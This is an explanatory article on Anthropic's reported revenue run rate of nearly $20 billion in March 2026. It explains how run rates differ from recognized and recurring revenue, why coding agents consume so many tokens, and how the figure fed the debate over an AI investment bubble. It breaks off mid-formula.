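# Anthropic's revenue run rate of nearly $20 billion in March 2026 and the AI bubble debate

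## What was reported in March 2026 and what a revenue run rate is

On 3 March 2026 Bloomberg reported that Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, had passed $19 billion in run-rate revenue. Run-rate revenue is revenue from a recent period scaled up to a year. A shop that takes in $10,000 in a month has a run rate of $120,000, regardless of its sales in earlier months. Bloomberg's sources put Anthropic's run rate at $9 billion at the end of 2025 and roughly $14 billion a few weeks before the report, so it had more than doubled in about two months. People soon cited the figure in the wider debate over whether the boom in AI investment is a bubble.

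Bloomberg did not name its sources, who asked for anonymity because the information was not public, according to the opening of its article, reprinted in TelecomLive's *Anthropic nears $20 billion revenue run rate amid Pentagon feud*. The sources credited the growth to strong adoption of Anthropic's models and products, including Claude Code, its tool for writing software. The payments news site PYMNTS reported in *Enterprises Drive Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue to $19 Billion* that Anthropic did not immediately answer its request for comment.

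Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, soon confirmed the run rate in a talk to investors at Morgan Stanley's annual technology conference. *Anthropic is going to be just fine*, a newsletter dated 4 March by the technology journalist Alex Heath (2026), reported that Amodei said the company had added $6 billion of annualized revenue in the previous month alone, bringing the total to over $19 billion.

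A gain of $6 billion in February does not quite fit Bloomberg's numbers, which show a rise of $5 billion, from $14 billion to $19 billion. The most likely explanation is timing. Anthropic published the $14 billion figure on 12 February, so a gain of $6 billion over the whole month implies a run rate of about $13 billion at the start of February. Rounding could also explain the difference, since a rise from $13.6 billion to $19.5 billion is $5.9 billion but could be reported as a rise from $14 billion to over $19 billion. The $19 billion figure seems to date from the end of February. When Anthropic announced in April that its run rate had topped $30 billion, Palazzolo wrote in *Anthropic's Compute Crunch Strikes Again* that it had grown 58% since the end of February, which implies a run rate of about $19 billion at that time.

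The starting figure is also slightly uncertain. Heath recalled Amodei telling an audience at Davos in January that the run rate had nearly reached $10 billion by the end of 2025, whereas Anthropic's later announcements put it at approximately $9 billion. Neither discrepancy makes much difference to the overall account.

Anthropic's run rate grew faster than the company had planned. Reuters' *Anthropic aims to nearly triple annualized revenue in 2026, sources say* (2025), published in October and again citing unnamed people, reported internal targets of $9 billion by the end of 2025 and, for 2026, $20 billion in the base case and $26 billion in the best case. By the start of March 2026, Anthropic was within about $1 billion of the base case, with ten months of the year left.

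### The company and its February funding round

According to Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei led a group of former researchers from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in founding Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its stockholders' financial interests. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, gives that purpose as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. Its main commercial product, Claude, is a large language model, a system that learns patterns from large amounts of text and uses them to generate new text. The US District Court for the Northern District of California wrote in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that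 Claude can also act as an agent when it has access to tools, carrying out tasks without step-by-step direction from the user.

Anthropic charges for Claude in two main ways. Companies and software developers can connect their own programs to the model and pay by the token, a small unit of text (a short word or part of a longer one) that the model reads or writes. Other customers pay a fixed subscription for products built on Claude, which include Claude Code and, since January 2026, Cowork, which applies Claude Code's abilities to office work. Businesses can also buy access to Claude through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms. Amodei said in January that business customers made up 80% of the company's trade, PYMNTS reported. To serve its customers, Anthropic mainly has to buy compute, meaning the chips, data centers and power used to train and run its models.

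The $14 billion figure in Bloomberg's report came from a fundraising announcement. On 12 February Anthropic (2026) said that it had raised $30 billion at a "post-money" valuation of $380 billion. Post-money means that the valuation includes the new cash, so the investors valued the existing business at $350 billion. GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, and the American investment firm Coatue led the round, and D. E. Shaw Ventures, Dragoneer, Founders Fund, ICONIQ and MGX co-led it. The $30 billion included part of the investment that Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia had already promised. The Stack's *Anthropic raises $30bn at $380bn valuation* ranked the round as the second-largest private funding round in history, behind the $40 billion that OpenAI raised in March 2025.

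Sacra puts Anthropic's valuation at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and $183 billion that September. The February 2026 valuation was about six times the March figure and double the September one.

Anthropic disclosed other figures along with the run rate. Claude Code alone had a run rate of over $2.5 billion, more than double its level at the start of the year. The number of customers spending over $100,000 a year had grown sevenfold in twelve months. More than 500 customers were spending over $1 million a year, up from a dozen two years earlier. Eight of the ten largest American companies by revenue used Claude.

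The customer counts are also based on run rates. Anthropic sorted customers by annualized spending, so a business could join the million-dollar group if its recent bills would total $1 million when continued for a year. The announcement gave no figures for profit, costs or revenue over any completed period. GIC (2026), the lead investor, repeated the company's run-rate and customer figures in its own statement, which is therefore not an independent check on them.

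Anthropic also wrote that its run rate had grown more than tenfold in each of the past three years. Whether that holds for 2025 depends on where the year starts. Anthropic's previous funding announcement (2025) put the run rate at approximately $1 billion at the beginning of 2025, and it grew ninefold to $9 billion by December. From February to February, the increase was tenfold or more.

### How the calculation works

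The usual rule takes one month's revenue and multiplies it by twelve:

run-rate revenue = revenue in the latest month × 12

In the spring of 2025 Osawa, Mascarenhas and Palazzolo, in *Anthropic's Claude Drives Strong Revenue Growth While Powering 'Manus' Sensation*, applied it to an Anthropic that was taking in a little over $115 million a month, which gives about $1.4 billion. The same sum in reverse shows what lay behind the March 2026 headline. A run rate of $19 billion means revenue of about $1.6 billion in one month, and the $9 billion at the end of 2025 means about $750 million. (Anthropic's own formula reportedly differs a little: it multiplies the last 28 days of usage-based sales by 13 and a month of subscriptions by 12, according to a Reuters Breakingviews item that the software developer Simon Willison (2026) quoted.)

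For a business with steady sales, the run rate equals the past year's revenue. When sales are growing, the run rate is higher, and faster growth widens the gap. For example, an imaginary company growing about 26% each month would double its monthly revenue from $100 million in December to $200 million in March.

| Month | Revenue in the month | Run rate (month × 12) |
|---|---|---|
| December | $100 million | $1.2 billion |
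| January | $126 million | $1.5 billion |
| February | $159 million | $1.9 billion |
| March | $200 million | $2.4 billion |

At the end of March, the company can truthfully announce a run rate of $2.4 billion, although its revenue for the quarter was $485 million. If its quarterly revenue had doubled each quarter over the past year, its revenue for the year would be about $909 million, and the run rate would be more than two and a half times that amount.

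By the same arithmetic, the run rate can understate future revenue. If the company's revenue keeps doubling every quarter, it will total about $14.5 billion over the next twelve months, six times the run rate. If growth stops in March, the total will be exactly $2.4 billion. If customers cut back to their December spending, it will be $1.2 billion. No one can tell from the run rate which of these will happen, because it uses only one month of data. Bloomberg's article described Anthropic as "on track" to generate almost $20 billion a year, which is right only in the sense that Anthropic would generate that much if its revenue continued at the same rate for a year.

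### Recognized revenue and recurring revenue

Recognized revenue is what a company books for a stated past period under accounting rules, which let it record a sale only as it delivers the service. If a customer pays $12,000 in January for a year's subscription, the seller books $1,000 a month, even though it received all the cash in January. Auditors check the annual totals. No accounting rules fix how a private company calculates a run rate. Muppidi, in *The Math Behind Anthropic's Mad Revenue Growth*, wrote that the growth of OpenAI and Anthropic had invited scrutiny of how they tally the figures they give out. The Next Web's *Anthropic's revenue run rate tops $65bn, a source says* notes that a run rate "flatters the most recent, fastest month".

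Headlines often blur the distinction between revenue and run rate. Two days after Bloomberg's report, the magazine Entrepreneur published *Anthropic More Than Doubled Its Revenue to Nearly $20 Billion in a Few Months* (Small, 2026). The line beneath the headline correctly called the figure a run rate. Anthropic had taken in far less than that. Its revenue for the whole first quarter of 2026 was $4.73 billion, as reported months later in Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026).

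A third measure, annual recurring revenue (ARR), is more easily confused with run rate because the names are similar and press reports often treat the two as the same. The term comes from subscription software companies. Strictly, ARR is the total yearly value of the contracts in force on a given day, excluding one-off sales. A customer who has signed for $1.2 million a year adds $1.2 million to ARR, and the seller can expect that money at least until the contract is due for renewal.

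Customers who pay by the token make no such promise. They can spend $100,000 in February and nothing in March without breaking any agreement, but the run rate still multiplies February's spending by twelve, just as it does a subscription payment. In May, Willison (2026) discussed an extreme case from Axios, in which an anonymous consultant said a client had spent half a billion dollars in one month after failing to limit its employees' use of Claude. The story is third-hand and may well be exaggerated, but as Willison pointed out, a month like that adds $6 billion to a run rate. It would add nothing to ARR in the strict sense, since the client had signed no contract to spend that much again.

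None of this makes the $19 billion figure false. Willison also argued that figures in Anthropic's funding announcements deserve some trust, because lying to people who have just invested billions would be securities fraud and a later prospectus would expose the lie. That argument covers the $14 billion figure, which Anthropic published itself. It applies less directly to the $19 billion, where it relies on Amodei's remarks to investors. In both cases, it is a reason to believe that Anthropic calculated the figure honestly, but not that customers would keep spending at the same pace.

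### The price set against the run rate

Investors often compare companies by their revenue multiple, which here means valuation divided by run-rate revenue. When Anthropic announced its February round, its valuation was $380 billion and its run rate was $14 billion, a multiple of about 27. Three weeks later, the run rate had grown to $19 billion, which lowered the multiple at the same valuation to 20, a drop of about a quarter.

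The multiple had been falling for a year. Anthropic was valued at $61.5 billion in March 2025, about 44 times its run rate of about $1.4 billion. In September it was valued at $183 billion, about 36 times its run rate of just over $5 billion. Someone who thinks the February valuation is reasonable can point out that the company had become cheaper relative to its run rate, even as its valuation rose sixfold from March 2025.

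When a company is growing, though, dividing its valuation by its run rate gives a lower multiple than dividing by its past year's revenue. If investors valued the imaginary company above at $24 billion, they would be paying 10 times its run rate and about 26 times its revenue over the previous year. A revenue multiple also leaves out costs, which are very large for an AI company. A December 2025 profile in Fortune cited forecasts, provided to investors, that Anthropic would spend $2.8 billion more cash in 2025 than it took in and would not break even until 2028.

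### Why the figure mattered

Bloomberg's article appeared on 3 March, during a dispute between Anthropic and the Trump administration. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons. In response, the administration moved on 27 February and again on 3 March to cut the company off from federal agencies and defense contractors. The District Court ruled the measures unlawful in August. The doubling of sales in two months suggested that Anthropic had entered the dispute in a strong position, but a figure for February could not show how customers would respond to events in March.

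The debate about an AI bubble began before the March report and extended well beyond Anthropic. By late 2025, AI companies were promising to spend so much on data centers that many investors had become nervous. OpenAI alone had signed deals worth more than $1 trillion, according to Fortune, and Amodei told the magazine that such announcements were "kind of frothy". Axios' *Anthropic raises $30B at $380B valuation* presented the February round as a sign that investors were still investing heavily despite worries about runaway spending. The debate had mostly lacked evidence that customers would pay for AI on anything like the scale of the investment. Anthropic's run rate of $19 billion, up from $9 billion at New Year, looked like some evidence that they would.

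Optimists see the reported run rate as evidence that customers want AI enough, and pay enough for it, to justify the boom. Others accept the revenue as real but argue that investment in AI and the valuations of AI companies have grown too large relative to it. The most sceptical doubt the figures themselves, arguing that run rates and the accounting behind them make the business look better than it is.

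## Why spending on Claude rose: coding tools, agents and business customers

All three readings depend on what customers were buying from Anthropic and why they began to buy so much more at the start of 2026. The prospectus divides the company's revenue into consumption, which is mostly payment by the token, and subscriptions. Consumption brought in $3.80 billion in 2025 and subscriptions $0.79 billion, according to *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻). In the first half of 2026 the figures were $13.06 billion and $3.22 billion, so consumption's share fell slightly, from 83% to 80%. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reported that tokens also brought in most of the third quarter's $16.95 billion.

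That 80% is the share of revenue from metered use, which is different from the share from business customers. In January Amodei said companies made up 80% of Anthropic's business, and Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, gave roughly the same share for "enterprise" in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) treated the two splits as one, with companies paying for consumption and individuals paying for subscriptions. But subscription revenue also includes the Team and Enterprise plans that companies buy, which Anthropic does not separate from its Pro and Max plans for individuals. If businesses account for nearly all metered use, their share of revenue must be somewhat above 80%, but the exact figure is unknown because some individual developers also pay by the token.

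Sales through Amazon, Google and Microsoft can involve either kind of payment. Their share of revenue rose from about 11% in 2023 to 32% in 2024, 47% in 2025 and 48% in the first half of 2026, 华尔街见闻 reported. For these sales, Anthropic counts the customer's full payment as revenue, including the part the cloud company keeps.

### What made up the $14 billion

Claude Code is the product most often credited with the growth. A developer describes a job in ordinary language, and Claude Code reads the existing code, plans the changes, makes them and runs tests. Anthropic released it as a research preview in February 2025 and to the general public that May. Its run rate reached $1 billion within six months of launch, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, and had passed $2.5 billion by 12 February 2026.

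Claude Code's run rate of about $2.5 billion was only about 18% of Anthropic's $14 billion total at the time. It accounted directly for a larger share of the recent growth, between a quarter and a third. Anthropic's total run rate had risen by $5 billion in the six weeks since New Year. Claude Code's had more than doubled over the same period, so it had added at least $1.25 billion. If it had stayed above the $1 billion it reached in the autumn, it had added at most about $1.5 billion.

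Anthropic did not break down the other $11.5 billion, but the later accounts allow a rough estimate. If consumption made up 80% of revenue in February, as it did over the first half of the year, it came to about $11.2 billion of the run rate. Customers can pay for Claude Code by subscription or by the token. Even if all Claude Code revenue was paid by the token, about $8.7 billion, or more than 60% of the total run rate, would have come from customers paying by the token for something else. In April, PYMNTS's *Anthropic Hits $30 Billion Run Rate as Enterprise Demand Accelerates* described such customers as companies connecting Claude to their internal systems and to the products they sell.

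Some of those products are coding tools that compete with Claude Code, such as Cursor, a code editor that can send its users' requests to Claude. Anthropic once depended heavily on Cursor, according to Amplifying's profile of Claude Code. The profile cites reporting that put Cursor's run rate in February at around $2 billion, about half a billion less than Claude Code's. If Cursor had paid all of that to Anthropic, it would have accounted for about a sixth of the $11.5 billion. The profile also mentions developers switching from Cursor to Claude Code. When they do, Claude Code's revenue rises, but Anthropic may lose some of what Cursor had been paying it, so not all of Claude Code's growth was new money for the company.

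Coding probably accounted for much more of Anthropic's business than Claude Code alone, since other companies' coding tools also run on Claude. The published figures don't include coding's total share.

### More customers, and larger ones

The number of customers spending over $1 million a year roughly doubled after the February announcement, to more than 1,000 in April, PYMNTS reported. Anthropic's run rate grew at about the same pace, from $14 billion in February to $30 billion in April. These customers account for at least $1 billion of the $30 billion, but the count doesn't show how much more they spend. The count can also rise without any new customers, because an existing customer joins the group if its annual spending goes from $600,000 to $1.2 million.

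The prospectus has a stricter count, based on what each organization actually spent over the previous twelve months. By that measure, the number of customers spending over $100,000 rose from about 20 at the end of 2023 to more than 950 by September 2025 and 11,900 by September 2026. No customer accounted for more than 10% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, though the five largest together brought in about a quarter.

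Existing customers seem to have contributed more to this growth than new ones. 华尔街见闻 quotes a net revenue retention rate of about 900% at the end of September 2026, meaning customers from a year earlier were spending roughly nine times as much. Anthropic excludes Pro and Max subscribers from this figure. Revenue in the third quarter was about twelve times its level a year before.

Revenue from Claude Code grew in the first six weeks of 2026 mainly because more people were using it. Anthropic said in February that Claude Code's weekly users had doubled since the start of the year. Its revenue had grown by a factor of between 2 and about 2.5, so revenue per weekly user had risen by a quarter at most. Anthropic also said that business subscriptions to Claude Code had quadrupled over the same period and that companies now brought in over half of its revenue.

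### Why an agent uses so many tokens

A new Claude Code user can be worth far more to Anthropic than a new chatbot user because agents process much more text. A language model keeps no memory between requests, so the program around it has to resend the whole history each time. This adds little in a short chat, but an agent may make dozens of requests to finish one task.

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a bug. The program sends the model the request, with general instructions and a list of the tools it can use. The model replies with a command to search the code. The program runs the search, adds the results to the history and sends the full history back to the model. The model's next command opens a file, and the program adds the file's contents to the history. After an edit, the agent runs the tests. If one fails, the program adds the error message too, and the model tries again.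 In every round, Anthropic charges for the full history as input tokens and for the model's new text as output tokens.

If the first request contains *s* tokens and each round adds *a* more, the total input over *n* rounds is:

input tokens = n × s + a × n(n − 1)/2

The second term grows with the square of the number of rounds, so long tasks quickly become expensive.

Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's most capable model at the start of 2026, had a list price of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. Opus 4.6, which succeeded it in February, cost the same. The table compares a chat reply, with a 500-token question and a 500-token answer, to a hypothetical but plausible task of 40 rounds. The task starts with 10,000 tokens and adds 2,000 per round, 500 of which the model writes.

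| | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chat reply | 500 | 500 | $0.015 |
| Agent task at full price | 1,960,000 | 20,000 | $10.30 |
| Agent task with caching | 1,960,000 | 20,000 | $1.99 |

With caching, Anthropic briefly stores text it has already processed. It charged a quarter more than the normal input price to store the text and a tenth of the normal price each time the model reused it. In the example, only 88,000 input tokens are new and the other 1.87 million are repeats, so caching cuts the bill by about four-fifths. The task still costs over 130 times as much as the chat reply. Doubling its length to 80 rounds would multiply the input by 3.6, to 7.1 million tokens.

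Measurements of real agents show similar ratios. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models, three of them versions of Claude, on 500 real software problems, with four attempts at each. On average, an agent used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-turn chat about code. Input tokens made up most of the cost, even with caching. The study used OpenHands, an open agent framework, and its newest Claude model was Sonnet 4.5, so the exact ratio may not hold for Claude Code with Opus.

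Their results also show that a larger bill does not necessarily mean more useful work. When an agent tried the same problem four times, the most expensive attempt typically used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest. Accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest attempts to the next cheapest, then levelled off. In the expensive attempts, agents reopened and re-edited files more often. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens per problem than OpenAI's GPT-5. Customers who pay by the token pay for this repeated work and for failed attempts. Part of Anthropic's consumption revenue therefore comes from inefficiency that better models could remove. Anthropic has since claimed that a later model, Opus 5.5, cuts the cost per task by about 40%.

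In the third quarter of 2026, according to the prospectus, employers spent an average of less than $75 a month on each Claude Enterprise user who did not use Claude Code, a figure that Rijo (2026) also noted in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*. The top 5% of Claude Code users on the plan spent about 20 times as much, or somewhat under $1,500 a month. At $2 a task, that would pay for about 35 tasks every working day. Few people would type that many detailed requests, but these users might run several agents at once or give them longer jobs.

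This link between tokens and revenue is weaker for customers on fixed subscriptions. *Claude Code is the Inflection Point* (O'Laughlin, Ontiveros and Nanos, 2026) gave the prices as $20 a month for Pro and $200 for Max. When a Pro subscriber starts using an agent, the extra tokens add to Anthropic's costs but bring in no more revenue until the subscriber reaches the plan's usage limit and pays for a larger plan.

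### The releases of the winter

Agents had been on sale for most of 2025, so their heavy token use does not by itself explain why growth sped up in January. Anthropic's run rate grew ninefold over 2025, an average of about 20% a month. At that pace, it would have reached about $13 billion by the end of February. It reached $19 billion, so about $6 billion of the $10 billion gain over those two months exceeded the earlier trend.

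Opus 4.5 came out on 24 November 2025. In *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, Willison (2026) calls it the first model with which Claude Code usually got things right. He had not used the tool daily before then, because he had to correct it so often that it hardly saved time. He recalls that he and many other developers tried out the new agents over the December holidays and were ready to use them for real work by January. His account fits the timing of the rise in revenue well, but it is one developer's recollection, written a year later when he already knew how sales had turned out.

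Cowork followed on 12 January. It could, for example, build spreadsheets from receipts and draft reports from notes. According to O'Laughlin and colleagues, four engineers built it in ten days, and Claude Code wrote most of the program. Rijo reported that, according to the prospectus, people adopted Cowork faster than they had Claude Code at the same stage, but it was still a research preview and Anthropic gave no revenue figure for it. Anthropic launched more than thirty products and features in January, including Cowork and a version of Claude for healthcare organizations that have to follow American privacy rules for medical records.

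Opus 4.6 arrived in the first week of February. It came too late to explain January's growth, though it may have contributed to February's.

Of these releases, Opus 4.5 is the most likely cause of the jump. It came out before the acceleration, and anyone already paying by the token could switch to it without signing a new contract. It would also have improved the products other companies had built on Claude, which might explain why so much of the growth came from outside Claude Code. However, OpenAI released new models for its own coding agent, Codex, in the same month, and Willison found that they had a similar effect. If better agents fully explained the jump, OpenAI should have gained business customers too.

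### Independent measures of use

Payment records from Ramp, an American company that provides corporate cards and handles bills for businesses, allow a partial check. Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* (2026) reports that 16.7% of the company's customers paid Anthropic in December and 19.5% did in January. The share rose to 24.4% in February, according to Ramp's *How did Anthropic do it?*, and to 30.6% in March, according to its *What drives AI adoption?* (2026). The share paying OpenAI fell from 36.8% to 35.9% in January and fell again in February.

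These figures, which come from outside the company, confirm that Anthropic was gaining business customers quickly. They also suggest that new customers accounted for only part of its revenue growth. Between December and February, the share of firms paying Anthropic rose by 46%, while its run rate rose by about 111%. If Ramp's customers were typical, the average paying business was spending about 45% more.

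There are good reasons to doubt that they were typical. Ramp's index counts a firm with one $20 subscription the same as a firm that spends millions. It tracks card and invoice payments, so a company that buys Claude through Amazon would probably appear as an Amazon customer. Sales through cloud providers make up nearly half of Anthropic's revenue.

Ramp's records show that businesses were adding Claude to the tools they already had, and that few were leaving OpenAI for it. In January, about 79% of Anthropic's customers also paid OpenAI, and both companies were losing around 4% of their customers a month. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, later suggested that Claude had also become fashionable, partly because of a backlash against OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon. The backlash may have helped in March, but it can explain little of the rise to $19 billion, since the dispute between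 Anthropic and the administration came to a head only on 27 February.

Activity on GitHub, a website where developers store and share code, provides a second check on Claude Code's growth. In early February, O'Laughlin and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Claude Code was writing 4% of all public commits (saved sets of changes) on the site. Anthropic quoted the estimate and added that this was double the share of a month earlier. That increase matches the doubling in weekly users that the company reported from its own records.

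Researchers can count these commits because Claude Code adds a line naming Claude as co-author to each one. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) used this line to collect 7.8 million commits by 185,517 people over 13 months. The method misses some use of Claude. Among 21,078 projects that contained a settings file for Claude, *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found a commit with Claude's signature in only 64%. The other projects may have used Claude without leaving a trace, or may have set it up but never used it.

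Commits are also a poor guide to revenue. A commit can be a single corrected word or a week's work, and a subscriber on a fixed plan pays the same regardless of how many they make. Most companies keep their code private, so public commits reveal little about the business customers who bring in most of Anthropic's revenue.

Adoption began before the winter's releases. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) estimated that 15% to 19% of GitHub projects already showed traces of some company's coding agent by mid-October 2025, and that the share was rising steeply. Opus 4.5 may have sped up this growth, but neither the GitHub counts nor Ramp's payment records can separate Opus 4.5's effect from that of the existing trend, the holiday experiments or the new budgets that many companies start in January.

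Anthropic's supply of compute also affected how fast spending rose. Kharazian wrote in March that the company was turning away revenue because it lacked compute, and pointed to usage limits on every plan. The limits alone are weak evidence, since any company selling a fixed-price plan has a reason to limit its heaviest users. But the prospectus also states that demand had exceeded the available compute. If that was true in February, some of that month's growth came from new capacity that let Anthropic serve customers who were already waiting, and the $19 billion run rate understated how much customers wanted to buy at Anthropic's prices.

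## The view that customer demand justifies the boom

Infrastructure bubbles tend to end with too much capacity and too few customers, and in 2025 AI seemed to be heading that way. Thompson (2026), in *The AI Vibe Shift Has Officially Arrived*, described the spending on AI data centers as the largest private infrastructure project in history and noted that many similar but smaller projects had been bubbles. By April 2026 he had changed his mind, because AI companies now seemed to be short of compute rather than customers. *So, About That AI Bubble*, an Atlantic article reprinted by Ubirata Online, is by a writer who suggested in September 2025 that AI was a bubble but also changed sides that spring.

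### Customers who are already paying

Supporters of this view argued that Anthropic's customers were already paying, whereas investors in a bubble pay for sales they expect later. The Atlantic argued that six months earlier, people who saw a bubble had pointed to facts while their opponents made promises about the future. It said these roles had since reversed, so the burden of proof now lay with the sceptics.

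The article also cited evidence from beyond Anthropic. By one estimate, the share of American businesses paying for at least one AI tool had risen from about a quarter at the start of 2025 to over half. Goldman Sachs researchers interviewed 40 software companies in mid-April and found that many were exceeding their AI budgets "by orders of magnitude", and that some were spending up to 10% as much on AI as on engineering labor.

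Exceeding a budget shows that employees wanted the tools, but not that the tools were worth the money. An experiment by the research group Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR) comes closer to testing their value. In 2025, METR randomly assigned software developers to do tasks with or without AI, and they took about 20% longer with it. When METR repeated the experiment with newer tools, the same developers were almost 20% faster with AI. The true gain may be larger, since some heavy users refused to take part.

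A gain of that size would easily cover the cost of a typical user, but perhaps not of the heaviest ones. If a developer costs an employer $200,000 a year and spends half their time coding, saving a fifth of the coding time is worth about $20,000 a year. The top 5% of Claude Code users on the Enterprise plan spend up to about $18,000.

Some customers soon asked whether the bills were worth it. Thompson (2026), in *The AI Boom Has Entered Its 'Wait, Is This Worth It?' Era*, cited reports in May that Uber and Microsoft had dropped some of their Claude Code licenses. Doug O'Laughlin of SemiAnalysis told him that companies normally spend too little on a new technology, then too much, then cut back too far before finding a workable balance between labor and AI. O'Laughlin also rejected the claim that demand would collapse once venture capital stopped subsidizing the price of tokens.

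### The search for a precedent

In April, after Anthropic announced a run rate above $30 billion, Jim VandeHei of Axios looked for any company, in any industry or era, that had grown as quickly at a similar size. He counted only "organic" revenue, excluding growth from acquisitions and government contracts. He reported in *Anthropic's unprecedented growth* that he couldn't find one. Zoom's revenue roughly quadrupled during the pandemic, but from a much smaller base. Google's grew from about $400 million in 2002 to $6 billion in 2005, and Anthropic's run rate rose by nearly four times that increase in a single quarter.

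The Google comparison sets Anthropic's run rate against Google's yearly revenue, which favors Anthropic. Comparing recognized revenue is fairer, and Anthropic's still grew more. It rose from about $4.6 billion in 2025 to $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. That increase is about five times what Google added in three years, and inflation since 2005 explains only a small part of the difference.

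ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, is a closer rival in revenue growth that VandeHei did not mention. According to FutureSearch, a forecasting firm, it went from $1 billion to $100 billion in yearly revenue in six years, compared with 14 for Google and 18 for Amazon. Its revenue slightly more than doubled each year on average, well below Anthropic's pace so far. Among American companies, Tesla and Meta grew fastest from $10 billion to $100 billion, each taking seven years, according to Epoch AI research reported by The Decoder. Anthropic will pass $10 billion in yearly revenue for the first time in 2026 and, if Goldman Sachs' forecast is right, $100 billion in 2027.

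Moderna is the best counterexample, although VandeHei's rule counts only "organic" growth and so excludes it, because governments bought most of its Covid vaccines. Its revenue rose from $0.8 billion in 2020 to $18.5 billion in 2021, a faster rise than Anthropic's ninefold growth in 2025 from a similar starting point. Those sales were real, but Moderna's revenue had fallen to $6.8 billion by 2023, which shows that record growth from paying customers can be temporary.

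Calling the growth "organic" also doesn't show what it cost, since a company can grow organically while selling below cost or while its customers pay with money raised from investors. VandeHei himself wrote that he had "no clue" whether there was an AI bubble. Later in April, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) called Anthropic the fastest-growing company in the history of American business, without repeating that caution. One journalist's unsuccessful search is weak support for such a broad claim, although the narrower claim that no large software company has grown this fast looks sound.

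### Compute as the limit on sales

Stratechery's *Agents Over Bubbles* (2026) gave the most detailed explanation of why demand had exceeded supply. Agents use many tokens and also need ordinary processors to run their tools. One person can direct several agents at once, so demand for compute can rise steeply even if few people use them. Stratechery had previously argued that AI was in a bubble, though a useful one, but in March it concluded that the large cloud companies were building to meet existing demand.

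Companies that sell compute have an obvious reason to say it is scarce, so prices are better evidence than their statements. Overbuilding should have made old chips cheap, but The Atlantic reported that an Nvidia chip released in 2022 cost more in spring 2026 than three years earlier, even though Nvidia by then sold three better ones. OpenAI had also closed its video-generation app to free up compute.

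Amodei said in May that Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth but that revenue and usage had grown 80-fold in the first quarter "on an annualized basis", Fortune (2026) reported. That means they roughly tripled in the quarter, since tripling every quarter for a year gives 81-fold growth. VentureBeat wrote that growth had outstripped the company's forecasts by a factor of eight, but revenue at the end of March was only about 1.7 times what a tenfold plan implied, because tenfold yearly growth means growing by a factor of about 1.8 each quarter.

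Anthropic had not bought enough compute for tenfold growth, Amodei had explained in February in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He described the risk of buying too much. Anthropic's run rate was about $10 billion at the start of 2026, and tenfold growth each year would take it to $100 billion by December 2026 and $1 trillion a year later. Data centers take a year or two to build or reserve, so Anthropic would have to commit to the compute long before it knew its sales. Amodei said that if it committed to $1 trillion a year and revenue came to $800 billion, nothing could save it from bankruptcy. With fivefold growth each year, revenue would reach only $250 billion by the end of 2027.

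Amodei therefore chose to buy less and accept that Anthropic might have to turn customers away. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*, compared this with rivals' capital spending plans for the year: $200 billion at Amazon, up to $185 billion at Alphabet, Google's parent company, and as much as $135 billion at Meta.

Anthropic's shortage is thus partly a result of its own caution, and it doesn't show that the industry as a whole has built too little. Anthropic got some of its additional compute from a data center belonging to Elon Musk, a competitor who could spare it, which suggests that some builders had more than they needed. Anthropic's caution also eased as sales grew. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put its compute commitments at roughly $800 billion by October and said it would "need more."

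### Uses beyond coding

Much of the surge came from software development, so the optimistic case also depends on AI becoming as useful in other work. The Atlantic cited an MIT study of some 3,000 white-collar tasks, in which human experts judged whether a model's work was good enough to send to a manager unedited. For tasks that take a person three to four hours, the success rate rose from 50% in mid-2024 to 65% just over a year later. The researchers projected 80% to 95% for text-based tasks by 2029, though they tested only chatbots, and agents can do more.

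Paul Kedrosky, an investor and prominent believer in the bubble, replied in the same article that code is unusually easy to automate because a computer can check whether it works. There is no such test for a legal brief or a marketing campaign. Experts can tell good briefs from bad ones, and models might learn to do so from enough examples, but a customer who has to check each result by hand saves less and will probably pay less.

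Even if demand spreads, competition could hold down the price of AI models, leaving little profit for the companies that make them. Stratechery thought agents had made this less likely. An agent combines a model with a "harness", the software that directs the model and checks its work, and the two perform best when one company designs both. Microsoft had wanted to treat models as interchangeable, yet it built its Copilot Cowork product around Anthropic's. That is a single case, and Cursor has succeeded with a harness that can use several companies' models, which suggests that one company need not design both.

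### Extrapolating the revenue

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, estimated in early 2026 when Anthropic would overtake OpenAI. It collected each company's reported run rates from the time they first reached $1 billion and fitted an exponential curve, which assumes that revenue multiplies by the same factor every year:

run rate after *t* years = starting run rate × (yearly growth factor)^*t*

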